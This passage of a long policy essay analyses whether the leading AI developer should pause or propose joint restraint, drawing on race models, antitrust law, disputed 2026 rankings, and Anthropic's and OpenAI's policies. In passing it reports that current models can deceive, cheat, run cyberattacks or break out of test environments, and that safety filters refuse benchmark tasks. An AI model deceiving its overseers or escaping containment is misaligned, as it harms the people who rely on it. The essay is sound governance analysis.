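A developer that uses only part of its lead to pause is still ahead when it resumes. It keeps all its influence if rivals copy whoever is first, and loses some if they respond to the size of the lead. It would lose all its influence only if that disappeared along with first place, which Amodei's footnote rules out.

Kaplan told TIME that it would make no sense for Anthropic to stop engaging with AI research and "most likely lose relevance as an innovator who understands the frontier". This fairly describes leaving the field, but he did not address smaller steps such as a short delay. A company that delays one training run by two months keeps its researchers, who can continue studying its existing models.

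Anthropic's record is evidence against the third premise. Amodei counts the Mythos delay among the occasions when the company gave up some of its commercial lead, but he also thinks the race to the top has worked. Both can be true only if a company can give up some of its lead and keep its influence. However, a remark from Anthropic after the White House Accord, that "you can't do safety from second place", supports the premise. The remark was on Calvin's list of complaints, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

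Giving up part of the lead may also be the only way to spread restraint. A company influences its rivals by example, so a leader that never slows down can encourage them to publish policies and admit evaluators, but not to slow down themselves. Discussing the promise Anthropic dropped, Williams and Freund argue that an actual pause would have been a credible sign that the company thought the risks were serious, and might have prompted others to solve the collective action problem. A risk report that calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies continuing would not have the same effect.

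None of the three premises excuses the leader from proposing restraint, because making an offer doesn't reduce its lead. If anything, the argument strengthens that duty. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) considers the defence that a company can't stop the race and can only run it more safely than others would. So8res is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who signed the November statement. He is unsure whether the defence succeeds, but he is confident that anyone who relies on it has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". A leader that keeps racing only because its rivals do should therefore be the most eager to propose restraint.

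### The promise to spend the lead later

Someone who favors keeping the lead can accept most of this and still say that now is the wrong time for restraint. On this view, the leader should build up influence while its models are fairly safe, then use its lead to slow down when the danger is close. Anthropic's policy contains a similar promise to delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead.

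The problem with this argument is that it always gives the leader a reason to delay restraint. While the models are fairly safe, there seems to be little to pause for, and the influence is still useful. When they become dangerous, having a careful company in front matters more than ever, so stopping looks worse. A growing lead gives the company more influence to protect, while a shrinking one leaves it less time to give away. The journalist Garrison Lovely concluded in February that a company that has decided the race is better with it taking part can never decide to stop racing.

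The philosopher Warren Quinn described a problem with the same structure in 1990. A man wears a device that causes pain, with a thousand settings above zero. Each week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he has a good reason to accept. In the end he is in agony and would return all the money to be back at zero. Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it, even though one more step will look just as attractive when he gets there.

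Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, saw a similar danger in the February policy. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, he worried that giving up fixed thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger grows gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Fixed thresholds had problems too, since Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. But this uncertainty is a reason to expect that the right time to use the lead will also be unclear.

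A developer that waits to use its lead may also lose it. If there is a 10 per cent chance each month that a rival catches up or steals the model, a developer that promises to use its lead in a year has only a 28 per cent chance of still having one by then. At 5 per cent a month, the chance is 54 per cent.

Past promises of this kind have a poor record. Mowshowitz writes that many people believed in 2022 that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and later believed that its scaling policy bound it to pause. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, agreed in February that the company's early statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and said he had shown poor judgement himself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and long-standing critic of the companies, could recall only one AI company leader who had kept a promise to do something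 safe and expensive later. He named Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board.

Anthropic's November measures are some evidence on the other side, because the company delayed a training run without being forced to by a public incident. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant expense. A six-week delay that put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, as the AI Futures Project estimates, hardly meets that description.

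Outsiders could trust a leader's promise to use its lead to slow down later if they could check along the way whether it was keeping that promise. The trigger would have to be something they can observe, such as a date or a test result that an outside evaluator certifies. Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely doesn't qualify, since only the company knows what it believes. The leader would also have to tell evaluators regularly how long it thinks its lead is, so that it could not claim afterward that it never had one.

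The leader could also give up its lead gradually. If it is six months ahead and halts frontier training for one week in every four, it loses about a week of its lead every four weeks, assuming its rivals keep their pace, so the lead would last about two years. Outsiders would know within four weeks whether it was keeping its word. If it instead promised to stop for six months when the danger became serious, they would find out only at that point, too late to do anything about a refusal.

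## When the lead is narrow

A leader that is one month ahead and halts for one week in every four will lose its lead in about four months. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so short leads are probably the usual case, and a duty that applied only to companies with long leads would rarely apply.

A developer's lead is the time it can spend on safety before rivals catch up, so a narrow lead leaves little room to pause. A company that is one month ahead and pauses for two while its rivals continue is a month behind when it resumes.

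The argument from leverage weakens less when the lead is narrow, but the runner-up then has nearly as much leverage as the leader. An offer from the leader matters mainly because every follower fears its next model. If the runner-up is only a month behind, the others have almost as much reason to fear the runner-up's next model, so a promise from the leader alone leaves most of their fear in place. The leader also has just a month in which it alone has first-hand knowledge of new dangers. It should still warn the others quickly, since the runner-up may be about to build the same thing.

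When the lead is narrow, the leader also causes only slightly more of the danger than the runner-up. In Gan's model, a laboratory that puts about 60 per cent of its computing power into research finishes a month before two rivals that put in 50 per cent. A new calculation from the model's formulas puts the leader's share of the total danger at roughly 35 per cent and each rival's at about 33. If only the most advanced model is dangerous, a one-month leader still adds all the danger, but stopping alone would remove it for only a month.

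### What a month is worth

Suppose a company is one month ahead of two rivals that are level with each other, and it pauses for two months while they continue. Under Gan's contest formula, a month's head start multiplies a company's odds against a given rival by about 1.08. Before the pause, the company's chance of winning the prize is 1.08 / (1.08 + 1 + 1), or 35 per cent. The pause leaves it a month behind, which lowers its chance to 0.93 / (0.93 + 1 + 1), or just under 32 per cent.

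The table repeats the calculation for races in which a month counts for more. Only the 1.08 is Gan's figure.

| Effect of a month's head start on the odds | Leader's chance before the pause | Chance after a two-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 1.08 | 35% | 32% |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 43% | 25% |
| Multiplied by 2 | 50% | 20% |
| Multiplied by 5 | 71% | 9% |
| First to arrive takes everything | 100% | 0% |

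In the top row, the lead is worth almost nothing. The leader can't claim that a two-month pause would ruin it, since it would lose only about 3 percentage points. But a follower would lose about as much from the same pause, so being ahead gives the leader no special reason to be the one that pauses.

In the bottom row, a leader that pauses for two months gives up the whole prize. That is a strong excuse for not pausing alone, but fear of coming second also does the most harm in this race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes how, when the winner gains a large enough advantage, competitors deploy early as if there were no risk, however large the potential catastrophe.

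### Cutting corners in a close race

The best-known model of this problem is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions).

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

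If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1 (a tenth of what a team would gain by dropping every precaution), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

The leader doesn't take more care because the second team would then cut its own precautions and overtake. Suppose the leader chose a safety level of 0.3. The second team could win with a level just under 0.2, which would be worth nearly 0.2 to it, while letting the leader win would be worth only half of 0.3, or 0.15. If the leader chooses 0.2, the second team no longer gains by overtaking, because it could win only with a level below 0.1, and letting the leader win is already worth 0.1.

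In this model, a leader with twice the lead can be twice as careful. A leader with a narrow lead is careless, whatever its intentions, because it expects the runner-up to cut corners.

The model has no luck in it, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add some. They study two states instead of several teams and keep nearly the same payoffs, but a state with score *k* now beats a rival with score *j* with probability

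e^(*mk*) / (e^(*mk*) + e^(*mj*)).

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *m* is near zero, the winner is almost random. As *m* grows without limit, the higher scorer becomes certain to win, as in the older model. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to win the race.

The next table gives the chance of disaster when both sides know the gap between them and enmity is at its maximum. The figures are new calculations based on Emery-Xu and colleagues' payoffs, for two levels of decisiveness they call moderate and high. A gap of 1 equals the most a state could gain by dropping its precautions.

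| Leader's advantage in capability | Moderate decisiveness (*m* = 5) | High decisiveness (*m* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 58% |
| 1 | 17% | 18% |

A narrow lead is almost as dangerous as no lead. With high decisiveness and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level rises from 0.20 to 0.24, but the follower's falls to 0.17.

How far this applies to AI companies depends on how decisive their race is. Gan's race lasts 18 months. If a company could save all of that time by dropping every precaution, Gan's formula would correspond to an *m* of only 1.35. With the same payoffs, two evenly matched rivals don't begin to cut precautions until *m* passes 2. Gan's race is still very dangerous, but for a different reason. Speed itself adds to the hazard, and each laboratory bears only part of that hazard.

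Decisiveness can also rise during a race. Early in the work on the atomic bomb, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans and British were much surer that the bomb would work, and the United States was spending heavily to build it. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race that became more decisive, and more dangerous, as success looked more likely. If AI follows the same course, a close race is safest early, when nobody can be sure that an extra month will matter.

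### Knowing how close the rival is

Both models also cover what competitors know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that, surprisingly, more of this information can increase the danger. The percentages here come from their formulas.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, maximum enmity, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
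| Five teams, otherwise the same | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. The strongest team wins, so the winner takes risks only when every team is weak. If all capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the second-strongest team is close behind, which happens more often. The last row is an exception, because capability varies so little there that even the strongest team is weak.

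Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the effect of public knowledge depends on decisiveness, *m*. With the values they chose, public knowledge is the more dangerous condition when *m* is above about 6 and the safer one below that. A state hurries when it learns that a rival is close, but both relax when they learn that one is far ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with two cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated the number of Soviet long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was far behind, built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information would probably have calmed that race. But in 1957 Sputnik showed the Americans that the Soviets were ahead in space but within reach, and they put a satellite into orbit four months later. Both cases were chosen to illustrate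 the model, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

A developer with a short lead should be more willing to disclose dangers than progress. Warning rivals that a new model can break out of its test environment helps them protect themselves. Announcing that it will finish a training run three weeks before the runner-up mostly lets the runner-up work out how much safety work it would have to skip to catch up. If the developers agreed to slow down, sharing progress would become useful, because each would need to know the others' positions to check that they were complying.

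### How much delay is enough

A narrow lead matters less if a short delay would make AI safe. In September Amodei was fairly hopeful about this. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to prevent later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them directly. He wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if it gained the extra year or two he hoped for and developers used the time well.

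Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, and thinks they need many years. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for a worldwide halt until developers can justify proceeding, which they think could take decades of research.

Gan's model suggests that part of this disagreement is about the goal. The figures below extend the earlier calculation, which assumes that all laboratories pause together at the start of the race and that computing power does not grow during the pause.

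| Length of the joint pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 1 month | 72% |
| 6 months | 57% |
| 1 year | 40% |
| 2 years | 18% |
| 3 years | 8% |
| 5 years | 3% |

A two-year delay removes about three quarters of the risk. That is a great reduction, but the remaining risk, almost one in five, is not very small. So Amodei could be right about what a year or two would achieve, and Lifland could be right that removing most of the rest would take a much longer delay. Lifland's dispute is with Amodei's later claim that the right choices could make the risks very small.

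The model can't be used to determine how fast safety research reduces risk, because Gan took that rate from an AI Futures Project example. If researchers learned half as much each month, the risk would be about 41 per cent after two years.

The American lead over China is shorter than Amodei's year or two, and much shorter than the many years Lifland has in mind. So Amodei's plan also requires China to slow down or the lead to grow. Barnett and Scher list staying ahead of other countries among the hard problems of any American national project.

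A single company's lead falls even further short of the time that safety needs. In Gan's model, if a company with a one-month lead paused alone for that month and its rivals kept their pace, the risk would fall from 75 to about 74 per cent.

### Less reason to pause alone, more reason to make an offer

A developer with a narrow lead therefore has only a weak duty to give it up, because doing so would gain so little safety. Anthropic made a similar point in June, writing that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

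The case for proposing an agreement is stronger when the lead is narrow. Neither of two close rivals can be careful for long on its own, and an agreement would give both more time. An agreement also requires the leader to give up less. A ceiling at the leader's present level of capability would let its followers catch up, which would erase a large advantage if the leader is a year ahead but a very small one if it is a month ahead.

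With the values used earlier for a year's restraint under grave danger, the prospects of a leader one month ahead are worth 0.51 with no agreement, 1.23 under a freeze and 1.20 under a ceiling. The leader therefore loses almost nothing by offering a ceiling, the fairer option, instead of a freeze. A self-interested leader should prefer a ceiling to racing once it puts the chance of catastrophe above roughly 4 to 8 per cent, depending on how heavily it discounts the future. For a leader a year ahead, the threshold was between 35 and 40 per cent.

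This changes if the first developer to arrive takes everything. A one-month leader that expects to win should then refuse a ceiling unless it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above about two thirds. It could still offer a freeze, which would leave the followers safer but certain to lose if the race resumed. Cheating would also be much more tempting, because a rival that trained in secret for five weeks could take the whole prize. Inspections would have to catch a cheat in less than a month.

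Research on pacts between states gives another reason for caution. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses bargains in which a follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. It finds that when the rewards of being first are high, such rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow. A close follower presumably has too good a chance of winning to give it up. A joint slowdown by companies requires less of the follower, which keeps its chance, but a company with a narrow lead should not expect its rival to drop out in exchange for other benefits.

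An agreement is also most urgent with the runner-up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another study of races between states, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. A company ten months behind leaves time for talks, but one that is a month behind may soon have to decide whether to use the technology.

### Offers from two companies at once

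If the top two companies are a few weeks apart, they can propose restraint together. Neither has to accept the role of leader or wait for the other to go first, and each can see the other commit. A joint proposal also removes most of the fear that keeps the rest of the industry racing. They would still need a condition covering the third company, which could otherwise overtake them both during the pause.

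Nobody has made such an offer with full terms. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* comes close. According to The AI Daily Brief, its signatories also included Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, but they did not commit their companies to anything. Anthropic came closer to terms in June, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It did not say what would trigger the pause or who would decide when to end it.

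Felstead explains the legal difficulty that Amodei concedes. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements among competitors to limit output, without hearing any justification. A joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output. In 1978 the Supreme Court also refused to let an engineers' association use public safety to defend its ban on competitive bidding.

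A company that pauses alone faces much less legal risk, because there is no agreement. The risk grows with each feature that would make a joint pause work, such as a firm commitment, a duty to notify rivals, verification and penalties. Felstead thinks a scheme would be easier to defend if each company signed a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who would test the models and trigger the pauses, though a court might still infer an agreement among the companies.

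On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the suit's name for Musk's AI company) for allegedly agreeing to slow their products' improvement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. Altman had said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption from competition law, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". No court has decided whether these statements amount to an agreement, but proposing restraint can expose a developer to the expense of a lawsuit even if nobody stops training.

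The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. These critics have a point, because two leading companies that jointly propose a freeze would also be protecting their positions. A ceiling that lets followers catch up would address this criticism better than an exemption would.

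Most of the competition experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Two co-leaders could request one together. A favourable letter would not protect them from private suits or from state attorneys general, whom federal enforcement decisions do not bind.

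A law would protect the companies better. Felstead argues that most of the problem would disappear if Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a stated threshold, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors to lobby together for legislation, so two nearly level companies that are afraid to promise each other anything can still draft terms they would both accept and ask Congress to impose them on everyone.

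## When it is disputed who leads

A rule that puts a duty on the leading developer requires knowing who leads, and at the end of 2026 nobody could say with confidence. Several rankings were available, but they put different companies first and mostly covered released models. Two companies can draft terms together without settling which of them is ahead.

### Rankings in the autumn of 2026

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) ranked OpenAI's model first on the index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that an Anthropic model had matched its score by late October. On 1 November the research firm SemiAnalysis launched a harder test, GDPx, with 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity. *Evaluating Recent Model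 Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that the lead on that test changed within the month. Anthropic also runs its own version of Epoch's index, and a Chinese technology report, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), gives the scores.

| Ranking | In front | Close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, after GPT-6 Astra came out | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 166 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 164 |
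| Epoch's index, 23 October | GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, level | Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both 166 |
| GDPx, 1 November | Opus 5.5, 12% | All others lower |
| GDPx, 26 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 19.3% | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 16.4% |
| Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, 4 December | Fable 5.2, 179.4 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 176.4 |

The disagreement is partly about which abilities to count. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics while Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. Small gaps on these scales also mean little. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in one report and 166 in the other, a difference as large as the one that separated first from second.

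Safety filters also distort the rankings. Kan and colleagues point out that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lose marks on GDPx because their filters block some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. They published a second leaderboard that leaves out those three fields and marks more gently, and they think either version could be called the correct one. OpenAI came first on both. Kan and colleagues also suspect that Google's Gemini 4 Neon did best in biology mainly because its rivals' models refuse more. A company with strict filters can therefore look weaker than it is in the fields where a lead is most dangerous.

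### Models that outsiders can't test

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 24 November, that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than any they sell. The article cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. According to these sources, an Anthropic mathematician used one of the models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory more than 150 years old. They also said that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do so, public rankings will stop tracking the frontier altogether.

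Ten days later, Jared Kaplan published some of the missing numbers in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's version of the index, nearly 7 points above Fable 5.2.

These scores give a rough estimate of Anthropic's lead in months. The scores of its best released models rose from 169.9 in June to 179.4 in November, or about 1.9 points a month. At that rate, Anthropic's 3-point lead over OpenAI on released models equals about six or seven weeks. The gap between Anthropic's internal model and OpenAI's public one is almost 10 points, or about five months.

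But OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November, and Anthropic had no index score for it. If that model scores 10 points above GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic has no lead, and if it scores higher, OpenAI leads. That would be a larger jump than Anthropic's own 7 points, but the comparison also favors Anthropic, as 机器之心 notes, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's as the public gets them.

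The only figure OpenAI has published for its unreleased model is its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. The new model scores 0.732 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, where lower is better. Anthropic's internal model scores 0.225, but this doesn't show that Anthropic is ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan saying that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

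### Chips, research speed and security

Chips are harder to hide than models, but counting them may not show who leads. Laws in California and New York rely on computing power to define frontier models, setting the line at 10^26 training operations. Yet most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever crossing the line in a single run, because better algorithms have driven most recent progress. Computing power still matters a great deal for experiments, and so for the speed of research.

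A difference in research speed can also reverse the ranking during a pause. Suppose Company A's best model is two months ahead of Company B's, measured at A's pace, but B's research is 50% faster. B will match A's present model in about six weeks and overtake A in four months. A leads today, but a duty that starts after B overtakes it would fall on B. Assigning the duty in advance requires forecasting both companies' research speeds, which they guard as closely as their models.

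Even the company in front has another reason to doubt its lead, because stolen weights would erase it and nobody there can be sure whether a theft is possible or has already happened.

### Claiming first place and denying it

A company gains customers, staff and investors by being first. If first place also carried a duty to slow down, the same company would want to appear second when the duty applied. It could present itself both ways without lying. "Our model is the best" is a claim about released products, and OpenAI and Anthropic can each cite a respectable ranking from the table above to support it. If asked about the duty, either could truthfully reply that it doesn't know what unreleased models its rivals have.

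The duty could even discourage a company from finding out whether it leads. If the duty binds only a developer that has good evidence of its own lead, a developer without that evidence is exempt, so its managers have little reason to study their rivals' progress to learn whether the duty applies.

Anthropic has already faced a version of this problem. Williams and Freund write that under the company's old safety policy, a finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to make that finding. Its new policy requires less when a model crosses a threshold, but some of its promises now depend on a finding about Anthropic's rivals, which is even easier to avoid.

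### Appendix A of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the clearest case of a company tying duties to its position in the race. Anthropic adopted this approach in February, when it gave up its promise to pause alone. Appendix A lists the three promises that depend on competitors. The change log shows no changes to them since February, though Anthropic has twice reworded the threshold on which two of them depend. The latest version seems to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

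| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
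| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower expense | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first promise is a special duty in the full sense, since it applies to Anthropic only when Anthropic is ahead. It requires Anthropic to use its lead to delay, but never requires it to fall behind. If Anthropic were six months ahead and considered a lead of under two months no longer significant, it would delay for at most four months. The policy does not define "significant".

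To start the delay, Anthropic would need clear evidence about what other companies will soon be able to do, which is the information they keep most secret, but it could end the delay just by changing its mind. The delay would make that more likely, because rivals would catch up in the meantime. Anthropic concedes in the preamble to the appendix that it will often know too little to tell whether one of these situations has arisen, and that it will then have to rely on its own judgement.

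"Highly capable" is a demanding standard as well. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also qualifies if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly the main cause. In July the company clarified that it would not count a case in which AI greatly sped up research but the overall pace of progress stayed constant because other sources of progress were slowing.

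Public models probably still fall short of this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Internal models may be closer. As early as February, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had reached an older, easier research threshold, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

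The larger gap is in the situations the table doesn't cover. If Anthropic and a less careful rival both had highly capable models a month apart, Anthropic would have neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful competitors, and no promise in the appendix would require it to delay. The same is true of a race in which nobody knows who is ahead. These are the most likely situations at the end of 2026, and a careless rival makes them the most dangerous. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and since April the policy has stated that the company remains free to pause. But this doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing, and it would have the same freedom without a written policy.

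Anthropic's policy does require it to describe its position in one circumstance. If Anthropic judges that the industry's models pose a high risk, and defends its decision to continue partly by pointing to the risk from other companies' models, its regular risk report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs. Its board and the trust that oversees it must approve any report in which this defence plays a major role. Appendix A has no similar rule for a decision that Anthropic isn't in the lead. Extending the requirement to such decisions would be a modest reform that would at least put them on record.

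### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised restraint if it was behind, rather than if it was leading. It worried that the last stage before artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

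Under OpenAI's clause, the company behind has the duty to give way and help the leader, which keeps going. Compared with a pause by the leader, this has the advantage of giving the leader time to be careful without giving up first place. But it puts great trust in the leader, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival deserved that trust. A company that doesn't want to withdraw can always judge its competitor insufficiently safety-conscious. The clause also doesn't settle which rival to assist if two both had a better-than-even chance of success.

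A company can avoid its obligation under Appendix A by falsely denying that it leads, and under the Charter by falsely claiming that it leads, or at least that nobody else is close. A developer bound by both rules would have to slow down if it admitted to a clear lead and stop competing if it admitted to trailing a careful rival. It could still avoid both obligations by claiming that the race was too close to call. As of December 2026, the Charter's clause had not led OpenAI to stop competing with any of its rivals.

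### Three companies, each 40 per cent sure

Suppose a rule puts the duty on any company that is at least 90 per cent sure it leads. If three companies each think they have a 40 per cent chance of being the leader, one of them probably is, but the rule binds none of them.

The estimates add up to 120 per cent, which can happen without anyone being careless. Each company may know how good its own best model is but only the range in which each rival's model falls. A company whose model beats 63 per cent of that range will then put its chance of beating both rivals at 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40 per cent. All three companies can be in this position at once without knowing that the others are. To be 90 per cent sure of leading, a company would need a model that beat about 95 per cent of the range.

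The table applies this reasoning to other thresholds. It assumes that each company's model is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, independently of the others.

| Confidence at which the duty binds | Chance that it binds the real leader | Average number of the other two that it also binds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.23 |
| 40% | 75% | 0.36 |
| 20% | 91% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 97% | 1.08 |

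A 90 per cent threshold almost never binds a company that isn't the leader, but five times in six it binds no company at all. Anthropic's "clear evidence" may not mean exactly 90 per cent, but any threshold close to that would have much the same result. Lower thresholds bind the leader far more often, but they also bind followers.

### Binding every company that might be first

One way to repair the rule is to accept that it will also bind some developers who are not in the lead. For a duty to make an offer or warn others of a danger, a threshold of a 10 or 20 per cent chance of leading seems right, because a runner-up that makes an unnecessary offer loses very little and may do some good. That threshold seems too low for a duty to halt, since a follower that stops while an unbound rival carries on loses ground for a modest gain in safety.

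The sacrifice could instead rise with a company's chance of being first. If a company certain of its lead ought to stop for ten weeks, one that is 40 per cent sure would stop for four. In the example, all three companies would then stop for four weeks, whereas under the 90 per cent rule none would. If they stopped at the same time, frontier development would pause without changing their ranking.

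Both versions depend on each company's honest estimate of its own chances, and a company that would be bound at 40 per cent can report 35. A test that outsiders can apply would be harder to evade. For example, the duty could cover every developer whose released model scores within some margin of the best released one. Anthropic's internal model is about 7 points ahead of its public one, so a margin of 7 points would be a reasonable start. In October that would probably have covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which looks about right. But this test would miss a company that kept its best models unreleased and sold only weaker ones, and it would give companies a reason to do so.

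### Asking outside evaluators

Evaluators working inside the companies could compare the unreleased models directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to give staff from several independent organisations the kind of access its own risk assessors have. These staff would monitor how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These measures relate to research speed, which public rankings leave out.

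The evaluators would need to run the same tests, in the same settings, at every company that might be ahead. Having several organisations run tests at one company wouldn't be enough unless at least one of them also ran tests at its rivals.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) previews the difficulties. METR had extensive access to Anthropic and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about what it meant.

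Redaction matters less than uncertainty for the question of who leads, because the evaluators could publish a verdict without the evidence. If people with extensive access to one company can't agree on how fast it is moving, they will struggle to rank two companies a month apart. The verdict could also be out of date by the time it arrives. Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days, and a one-month lead could have vanished by then.

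A published verdict could also make the runner-up hurry, as in models of close races. The evaluators could limit this danger by telling each company privately whether the duty applied to it, but a company told that it did not would know that another company was ahead. Evaluators could instead certify which companies were within, say, three months of the frontier, and the duty would apply equally to all of them. This coarser finding would do less harm and be easier to get right.

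### Limits that need no leader

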